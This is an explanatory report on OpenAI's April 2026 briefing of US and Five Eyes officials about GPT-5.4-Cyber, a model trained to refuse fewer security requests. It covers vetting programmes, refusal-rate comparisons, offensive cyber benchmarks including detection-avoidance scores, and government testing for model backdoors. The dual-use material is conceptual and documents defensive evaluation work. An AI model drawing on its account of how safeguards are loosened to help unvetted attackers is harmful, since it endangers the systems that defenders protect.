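# OpenAI's April 2026 demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber to US officials and its offer to the Five Eyes

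## Why governments wanted AI models that find software flaws

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests about computer security. OpenAI released it to vetted users on 14 April 2026. On 21 April the company showed it to about 50 US government cyber defenders in Washington, and it began briefing the Five Eyes governments (the United States and four close intelligence partners) so that it could vet them for access. Government agencies run a lot of old software, which foreign states and criminals routinely attack. By then, AI models had also become good enough at finding flaws that officials had to worry about who else would soon use them.

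### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a tax office runs a program that asks for the taxpayer's name. The programmer reserved memory for 40 letters but forgot to make the program check the length. Nearly all names fit, so nobody notices for twenty years. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens the system's security. Typing 60 letters may only crash the program. But if the next part of memory records whether the user is an administrator, an attacker can choose the extra letters to overwrite that record and then read everyone's tax returns. That input is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. A patch is a corrected version of the program, which here might add one line that rejects long names, and it protects the tax office only after someone there installs it.

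Real flaws can go unnoticed for at least as long. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

Writing an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, and for a long time few people had the skill. Mythos Preview differed from earlier models most in its ability to write exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two Anthropic models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Anthropic was testing its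 own product, but the British government's testers also found a large improvement.

A patch also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. When the tax office's supplier publishes the new version, anyone can compare it with the old one, find the added line and work out what it was meant to stop. Security researchers use the term "N-day" for a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched, and "zero-day" for one that the software's makers have not yet discovered. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn N-days into exploits too, so an office that installs patches late runs a bigger risk than it used to.

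Flaws were also being found much faster than they were fixed. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the backlog arose because Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before sending them to maintainers.

### Why models refuse some security requests

A defender at the tax office and a thief would both start by looking for the missing length check. People in the field call such work dual-use because it serves both defence and attack. Anthropic did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to break into computers. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made it better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

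A request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone might type to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI trained its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords, and uses automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity. Both measures also affect honest users. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use questions.

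OpenAI responded by vetting users more closely. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a programme that gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. GPT-5.4-Cyber took this further. It is a permissive model, meaning that its developer trained it to refuse fewer requests in a sensitive field. A permissive model need not be more skilled than the ordinary version, and much of its value to a defender may come from answering requests that the ordinary version would refuse.

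### Why public agencies are exposed

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, ranked 69 old federal computer systems by how badly they needed modernising. The 11 most in need were between 23 and 60 years old and served agencies with responsibilities including taxes, health care and defence. Seven had known vulnerabilities, four had unsupported hardware or software, and eight used outdated programming languages. Two Treasury systems, for example, are written partly in COBOL, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems.

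Tools that find flaws are of limited use when the flaws cannot be fixed. One of the 11 systems, at the Environmental Protection Agency, is 51 years old, and GAO reports that the agency cannot fix its known vulnerabilities without modernising it. The agency plans to finish that work in December 2028. Until then, finding another flaw there would do little good, except perhaps to help staff decide what to watch or disconnect from the network.

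Where a patch does exist, agencies have to install it in time. On 10 June 2026, seven weeks after the Washington event, CISA (2026), the agency that oversees the security of civilian federal networks, ordered federal agencies to deal quickly with high-risk flaws and leave lesser ones for later. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies now have three calendar days to fix, disable or take offline anything with one of the most serious flaws. Many other flaws get two weeks, and the least serious get up to two months. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders could no longer take weeks to fix systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk, and presented the order as a first response to the new AI models. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP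 flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

This work needs people, and the British government was short of them. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. In several departments, more than half of the security team posts were vacant. Departments blamed the salaries they could offer and civil service recruitment. The same departments reported at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and 120 of them had no fully funded repair plan. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

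An employer short of specialists has an obvious reason to want a tool that does some of their work. But the tool can also add work, because someone has to check each flaw it reports and get it fixed.

### The Five Eyes, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications, and the members' cyber agencies now also issue joint warnings about attackers. Each country runs its own agencies, buys its own software and has its own rules, so an offer to the Five Eyes is in practice an offer to five governments.

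Two government bodies that test AI models had GPT-5.4-Cyber before the Washington event. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on 16 April, states that the company had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine its hacking abilities and safeguards. Neither body's job is to defend government networks, and testing a model is different from using it on an agency's own systems.

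CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The centre has since changed its name. Its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although its assessment of a Chinese model released in June still carries the old initials. The likely reason for the change is an order that President Trump issued in September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"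 where they had written "artificial intelligence". According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in about April, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* illustrates its methods. Some of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company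 network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. It did conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. That alone was worrying for governments with the kind of systems that GAO and the National Audit Office describe. The institute mostly recommended ordinary measures such as regular security updates, access controls and good logging.

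Results like these changed the politics of AI in Washington. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety rules. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, by May 2026 the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting new models before release, and some officials wanted the government to get first access to the models but no power to block them. The Department of Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month.

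### April 2026 and the two ways of releasing a model

The events that led up to the demonstration took less than three months:

- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI starts TAC as a pilot.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gives selected organisations access to the model.
- **14 April:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber and says it will expand TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.
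- **16 April:** OpenAI names the first organisations to join the expanded programme, and says that CAISI and UK AISI have the model.
- **21 April:** OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal cyber defenders in Washington.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes as direct competitors. OpenAI's April releases may not have been a reply to Anthropic, however, as OpenAI officials pointed out that they had announced Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) months earlier.

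Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations it chose. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined at the launch, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The press figure of about 40 seems to leave out the launch partners. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally, though it hoped to offer others of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for the caution. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough to offer its general models widely, but it kept the permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

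OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes were more alike in practice than they sound. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, observed that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in an application form, which did not seem very different from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both companies' customer lists include Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's model with a three-tier verification programme that included the existing Glasswing members.

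OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) mentions defenders who protect public services, but on the day GPT-5.4-Cyber was released, the company told reporters that it was not offering the model to US government agencies. Axios reported that OpenAI was in talks with the agencies and would decide on access through its own governance and safety reviews. OpenAI held the Washington demonstration a week after the release.

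## The Washington demonstration and how it was reported

OpenAI held the demonstration on Tuesday 21 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* broke the story the next day and is the fullest account. The roughly 50 guests came from across the federal government, including the national security agencies, and most oversaw day-to-day cyber work rather than AI policy.

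OpenAI said it separately briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that same week. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes one of these sessions, a classified briefing that Thursday for House Homeland Security Committee staff. Anthropic gave the staff its own classified briefing the same day. According to a committee aide, the two companies discussed what their new models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and also a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

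Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, addressed the audience on 21 April. In 2023 Baker was the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy, one of its most senior civilian posts. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that she was already trying to bring OpenAI engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technical facts about AI. She worried that the country would try "a bunch of wrong things" first, and hoped it would find the right approach before a crisis forced it to.

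### What Lehane and Baker told the audience

Lehane defended OpenAI's decision to release its technology as both a widely available model with strong safeguards and a permissive one for vetted defenders. He said this would let more companies, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI tools.

A water utility would not necessarily run GPT-5.4-Cyber itself, and Axios does not report which of the two versions Lehane had in mind. Eight days after the event, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan with a foreword by Baker. OpenAI conceded in the plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate such models directly. It intended to reach them through intermediaries, such as large security vendors, firms that manage security for other organisations, and programmes that CISA supports. A contractor is therefore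 more likely to use the model on the utility's behalf.

Baker told the audience that OpenAI hoped government departments would help decide which uses of the model mattered most. It also hoped to work with them to build channels for sharing threat intelligence (information about attackers and how they operate) between different parts of the economy.

The action plan shows that OpenAI was offering the agencies a tool but also asking for information that only they had. It asked governments to help identify the federal missions, infrastructure and widely used software where its models could do the most good. It also wanted to learn sooner who the attackers were, which tools they used and how they got round the safeguards on AI models, partly because this would help OpenAI catch people misusing its own products. It proposed that the government set up a hub where AI and cloud companies could share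 such information in real time.

### Where the story came from

Nearly everything public about the event comes from that one Axios article, which gives little sourcing. The only claim it attributes to "a source familiar" is that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. It uses "Axios has learned", a phrase with which news organisations vouch for information without naming its source, to report that OpenAI was briefing governments and planned to get Five Eyes members vetted. Axios gives no source for the demonstration itself, the size of the audience or the executives' remarks. It paraphrases Lehane and Baker instead of quoting them, quotes nobody from the audience, and does not say whether a reporter was in the room.

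This is normal for an exclusive and is no reason to doubt that the event took place. Axios had also been the first to report on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week earlier, so it evidently had good contacts. But the article relies on what someone chose to tell Axios, and the only opinions in it about OpenAI's approach come from OpenAI executives.

Reuters picked up the story the same day. Palyekar and Singh's *OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports* credits the news to Axios and notes that Reuters could not independently verify it and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The lack of an immediate response is not a denial, but the Reuters report does not independently confirm the Axios story.

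Reuters wrote that OpenAI had "briefed" governments on a product and did not use the word "marketing". Calling it marketing would be defensible, since OpenAI wanted the Five Eyes governments to sign up and was competing with Anthropic for some of the same agencies. But that is an interpretation and should not be attributed to Reuters.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* attributes the description of the guests to the "source familiar", whom Axios had cited only on vetting. This small error gives the impression that an insider had confirmed who attended.

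### The workshop that Baker described to CNN

Baker came closest to confirming the demonstration on the record, in an interview with CNN. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Baker said OpenAI had recently held a hands-on workshop in Washington, where officials from across the federal government tested its latest model. She said the participants included the White House, the Pentagon, DARPA (an agency that funds military research) and the Department of Homeland Security.

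CNN gives no date for the workshop. The interview must have appeared around the end of April, because Gold mentions that OpenAI was publishing its action plan, which is dated 29 April. The workshop appears to be the 21 April event, which also brought together officials from across the federal government in Washington and was also about OpenAI's cyber capabilities.

Two details match less closely. Axios wrote of a demonstration, while "hands-on" suggests that the guests tried the model themselves, though one event could easily have included both. The phrase "latest model" is harder to explain. By the end of April OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.5, which came out about two days after the Washington event, going by OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Baker may have meant the latest model at the time of the workshop, the guests may have had an early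 look at GPT-5.5, or OpenAI may have held a second workshop. An early look would have suited Baker's stated aims. While GPT-5.5 was still in development under the name Spud, she said at the conference covered by Nextgov/FCW that she wanted cyber defenders to have a chance to understand it, and perhaps to patch flaws with it, as it left the laboratory.

Whether Baker was talking about the 21 April event matters mostly for establishing which agencies attended. If she was, at least four bodies sent people; otherwise, no attending agency has been publicly named. Even the four names are broad. For instance, CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, but Gold does not report whether anyone from CISA attended.

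Baker also told Gold that OpenAI did not believe it should decide alone who gets its tools and what comes first. She said the company would take some guidance from the White House. That goes further than her reported remarks at the event, but OpenAI would still decide on each applicant. Agencies might advise on priorities, but would still have to apply like anyone else.

### Briefing, vetting and access

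The April reports mostly describe stages before access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, though a reader could easily conclude that the US government and its allies already had the model. An official only has to attend to get a briefing. Vetting begins when someone applies to TAC and OpenAI checks who they are and what they want the model for. Once OpenAI approves them, they can run the model on real work. A security manager could have watched the demonstration on Tuesday and still been unable to try the model on her own agency's code the next day.

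On 14 April OpenAI was not offering the model to federal agencies. By 22 April it was vetting government applicants and, according to Axios, still working out with the agencies who would have access. On 28 April Sabin (2026), in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity*, described the company as "engaging" with federal, state and international offices to deploy the model, which does not mean that any of them had deployed it. The next day, in its action plan, OpenAI promised to expand access for government defenders "in the coming days", and Baker told CNN that the programme was opening to vetted offices at every level of government. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then beginning to make a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to the federal government.

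OpenAI had a reason to hurry, because Anthropic's relationship with the US government was unsettled. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its products in autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, and a court fight over the label was under way. The White House was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Sabin writes that OpenAI was "capitalizing on the confusion". Anthropic was still ahead in one respect, since Sabin named two government bodies that had Mythos Preview, the National Security Agency and CAISI. OpenAI had named only CAISI and UK AISI as having GPT-5.4-Cyber, and they had it for testing.

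Axios gives two slightly different accounts of when the Five Eyes briefings began. In its opening sentence, it reports that OpenAI "has been briefing" the allies over the past week, but it later reports that the company "is starting" the briefings "this week" to get members vetted and signed up. Palyekar and Singh repeat both versions, which can both be true if the first briefings took place on the Monday or Tuesday. The second version is more specific and safer to rely on. It shows that OpenAI wanted allied governments to apply, but not that any of them had applied, passed the vetting or used the model to defend a network.

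The action plan also suggests that allies would have to wait longer than US agencies for wider access. OpenAI expected to widen access for American government defenders within days, but promised to do so for "trusted democratic allies" only "over time". The plan did not mention the Five Eyes by name.

This is how things stood in late April, as far as the published accounts go:

| Group | Briefing | Vetting | Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber |
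|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Demonstration on 21 April | Under way for some applicants, whose names are not public | CAISI had it for testing; no agency known to be using it for defence |
| US state governments | Under way by 22 April | No details | OpenAI was working to arrange it |
| The other Five Eyes governments | Starting in the week of 20 April | The stated purpose of the briefings; no known applicants | UK AISI had it for testing; no agency known to be using it for defence |
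| Committees of Congress | Several in the week of 20 April | None reported | None reported |

*Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, confirms that NATO uses the company's models. It names the NATO agency OpenAI works with and puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) The Five Eyes briefings in April came with no details that specific.

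### What did not become public

Neither OpenAI nor the press has described the tasks the audience saw. GPT-5.4-Cyber might have searched source code for flaws, reverse-engineered a compiled program or written a patch, and a defender can infer little from success at one of these about the model's ability at the others. Companies choose the tasks for their own demonstrations, so even a full description would probably show the model at its best.

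No results were made public either. An official at one of the agencies in GAO's report would have wanted to know whether the model could handle old COBOL code, how many false alarms it raised for each real flaw, and how long staff would need to check them. If OpenAI answered such questions at the demonstration, its answers were not made public. The event is very poor evidence of how well the model works, though it is good evidence of whom OpenAI was courting.

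There is no full public list of guests, and no public list of applicants. Axios does not report how many of the roughly 50 guests later applied, which agencies the existing applicants came from, or whether OpenAI had turned anyone down. Some of this secrecy may be sensible, since revealing that an agency had asked for help finding flaws would tell attackers something about it. But it means outsiders cannot tell how much interest the demonstration created.

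No one who attended the demonstration appears to have published an account of it. Baker told CNN that OpenAI would return to Washington in the following weeks to hear what officials thought of its tools and policy proposals. Their answers do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether the demonstration impressed the people OpenAI most needed to persuade.

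## What GPT-5.4-Cyber could do

OpenAI gave no test scores when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. But it had tested the ordinary GPT-5.4 in some detail a month earlier, and in August it measured how a newer security model differed from the general model it was based on. Together, these results give a fair idea of what the model could have done for officials if OpenAI had approved them in April.

### How OpenAI changed GPT-5.4

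OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning GPT-5.4, which means training the finished model further on more specialised examples. OpenAI did not describe the examples in its announcement, but it said the resulting model refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what compiled software does without its source code.

Two things can stop an ordinary OpenAI model from answering a security request. The model itself may have learned to refuse, because OpenAI had given its models safety training specific to hacking since GPT-5.2. Separate software also screens requests and can block them. OpenAI can loosen that screening for people it trusts without changing the model, and this is roughly what most approved members of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) got. To change what the model itself refuses, OpenAI has to retrain it.

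Retraining mattered far more for the most sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the later model GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, describes a test of how often models complied with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several flaws into one exploit. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% of the requests. It complied with 2.0% when the screening was removed for vetted users, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

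The test deliberately used requests that sound like attacks, so it shows little about everyday jobs such as reviewing code. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-5.4-Cyber. But the results explain why the company trained a separate model instead of just switching off the filters for approved users. They also suggest that early versions still refused many requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a later model, complied with only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. OpenAI's first attempt was probably not much more compliant.

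### Checking a device without its source code

Suppose a water utility buys a controller that switches its pumps on and off over a network. The controller runs firmware, the software built into a device. The manufacturer wrote the firmware as source code, which people can read, then compiled it into instructions that the chip carries out. Compiling usually strips out the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to parts of the program. The utility gets only the compiled version, and the manufacturer may not want to share the source code or may have gone out of business.

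An engineer at the utility wants to check the controller before connecting it. She can often download the firmware, because manufacturers publish updates. She unpacks it and runs a decompiler, a standard tool that turns the chip's instructions back into something like source code. The result is very hard to read. The part that checks passwords might appear as function 2,217, with numbers for variable names. A person can take days to understand a few such functions, and a device may have thousands.

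A language model can read the functions in bulk, suggest what each one does and give it a sensible name. It can also trace what happens to data that arrives over the network. It might find that one function copies a message into memory without checking its length, the same mistake as in the tax office's program. Or it might find that the controller accepts an undocumented password that the manufacturer built in. The engineer then has to test the finding on a spare controller, because decompiled code is only a reconstruction and the model may have misread it. If the flaw is real, she reports it to the manufacturer and keeps the controller off the wider network until a fix arrives.

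Malware analysts routinely need to reverse-engineer software because they rarely have its source code. But an attacker could also reverse-engineer the same controller's firmware, so a cautious model would be expected to refuse such requests.

### Was the model more skilled or only more permissive?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, it wrote that it had primarily trained the model to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

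The company illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for it. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one that a defender could use to check whether a patch worked, but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for live systems and tried it on a local test service. In this example the models differed in which tasks they refused, and OpenAI did not suggest that the ordinary model lacked the knowledge.

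OpenAI had described GPT-5.4-Cyber differently three weeks earlier, when it said that it had fine-tuned the model for "additional cyber capabilities" and that the model "enables new capabilities", including binary reverse engineering. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) took this to mean that the model had capabilities the standard version lacked.

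That reading is probably too generous, because the ordinary GPT-5.4 could already reverse-engineer software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed a March test in which it had to download a web server's compiled program, reverse-engineer it and use what it learned to break into the server. In May OpenAI also listed binary reverse engineering among the jobs approved users could do with the general-purpose GPT-5.5 once the company had loosened its filters.

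Much of what OpenAI called a new capability was probably permission to do what GPT-5.4 could already do. The extra training may well have also made the model better at reverse engineering. To show that, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.4-Cyber with GPT-5.4 on the same compiled programs, and its announcement includes no such comparison.

This affects whether it is worthwhile for an agency to apply for the special model. A team that mainly reviews its own code might do as well with a general model and looser filters, which OpenAI was recommending for most security work by May. If a team tests its agency's systems by breaking into them, it would encounter refusals much more often and gain more from GPT-5.4-Cyber.

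### What the "High" rating meant

OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards they need. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of exploits for them.

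OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5.4 could do either. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that every one had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. A model that misses any threshold is not High. GPT-5.4 reached them all, and OpenAI treats any model that does so as High because it cannot rule the possibility out.

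OpenAI had used the same reasoning for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to get the corresponding safeguards.

Some coverage reported this precaution as a finding. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) said the model scored 88% on one of the three tests and that this showed it could plan and carry out cyberattacks independently. But OpenAI writes in the system card that even excellent results on all three tests would not be enough to prove that a model is High.

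The rating also helps explain why GPT-5.4-Cyber existed, because treating GPT-5.4 as High meant adding safeguards that could get in defenders' way.

### How GPT-5.4 did in tests

The 88% figure comes from capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of test that UK AISI also uses. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a Linux computer with common hacking tools and used only professional-level challenges, each requiring at least two linked steps. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI drew the challenges from public collections, so the model's training data might have included discussions of some of them.

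CVE-Bench tests consistency, with a score that reflects how often a single attempt succeeds. It uses real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges. GPT-5.4 had to probe each application from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw. It did better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general model, but worse than GPT-5.3-Codex.

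OpenAI's third test, the Cyber Range, comes closest to a real attack. In each of 15 scenarios, the model enters a simulated network with a broad goal, plans how to reach it and combines several weaknesses to do so. It gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds.

OpenAI also gave a nearly finished version of GPT-5.4 to Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Irregular set the model short challenges in three areas and allowed up to 1,000 turns for each. Irregular also used CyScenarioBench, a set of long scenarios in which a model has to plan, respect constraints, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes.

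| Test | Run by | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range | OpenAI | Passed 11 of 15 scenarios (73.33%) |
| Short challenges: attacking networks | Irregular | 88% average success |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws, including reverse engineering | Irregular | 73% average success |
| Short challenges: avoiding detection | Irregular | 48% average success |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Solved 5 of 11 scenarios; 11% average success |

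GPT-5.4 was good at single steps but much less reliable over a long attack. It solved five of the long scenarios, but only 11% of its attempts worked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the weakness to scenarios that require coherent reasoning over a long sequence of actions.

The model also struggled to stay hidden. One of the four Cyber Range scenarios it failed had detection rules and temporarily locked out a model that tripped too many defences at once. Avoiding detection was easier in most of the others than in a real network. OpenAI acknowledges that they lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, and the clutter that builds up in a network people use.

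These weaknesses matter less to a defender than to an attacker. The engineer with the pump controller needs help with one function at a time, and she doesn't need to avoid setting off her own alarms. OpenAI also treats its scores as a lower bound, because better prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more ability. GPT-5.4-Cyber was fine-tuned further, so GPT-5.4's scores may understate what the Cyber model could do.

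When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI already had a model that was better at hacking, GPT-5.3-Codex, which had passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. A later general model, GPT-5.5, also outperformed GPT-5.4. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all of the short challenges and more of the long scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success.

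### The government evaluations

The tests by CAISI and UK AISI were potentially more informative because they had GPT-5.4-Cyber itself. OpenAI gave no results when it announced the tests. A useful evaluation would run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber on the same tasks to separate gains in skill from the effect of fewer refusals. It would also check what GPT-5.4-Cyber still refused, since a version that helps with anything would be much more dangerous if a malicious user gained access to an account.

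Claude Mythos Preview's 73% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks and GPT-5.4's 73.33% on the Cyber Range measure different things. UK AISI counted the share of attempts that succeeded, while OpenAI counted the share of scenarios in which at least one of 16 attempts did, so a model that usually failed could still score well on the Cyber Range.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and CyberGym

OpenAI soon began to train its security models for skill as well. In June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the company called the new version "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The update scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model.

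Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built CyberGym from 1,507 flaws in open-source software that had already been fixed. The model gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. An automatic check then runs the input on the old and fixed versions, and the model succeeds only if the old version fails and the fixed one does not.

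This work is useful because maintainers often receive vague reports of a problem and cannot fix it until they can reproduce it. But CyberGym does not test whether a model can discover a flaw that nobody has described, or turn a crash into an exploit. Crashing the tax office's program by typing 60 letters would count as a success, and the model would not have to work out which letters make the user an administrator.

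The gap between the two models is also small. If both attempted the full set, 1.8 percentage points is about 27 flaws, a difference that could easily come from the tools each model was given or how long it was allowed to work.

Even in August, defenders could not assume that OpenAI's specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than the general GPT-5.6 Sol at every security task. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to improve at certain tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and building chains of exploits. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse on a test of finding flaws in a body of code and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, under the standard limit of 300 turns, though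 the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

### GPT-6 Cyber and whether the flaws are real

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November, along with its system card. At first, only a few approved customers could use the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and trained to stay within the limits researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) counts it as the company's fourth cyber model of the year.

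GPT-6 Cyber's rating reflects how much OpenAI's models had improved since spring. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical, the level above High. In August it had still rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Still, benchmark scores do not address the common complaint that many of the security flaws AI models report are already known or of no practical use to an attacker. Long lists of such flaws would waste the time of the understaffed teams that governments rely on.

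In April OpenAI could offer only indirect evidence against this. It said that Codex Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 flaws of critical or high severity. A fixed flaw is better evidence than a reported one, because someone thought it worth fixing. But Codex Security is a different product, and the announcement did not credit GPT-5.4-Cyber with any of the fixes.

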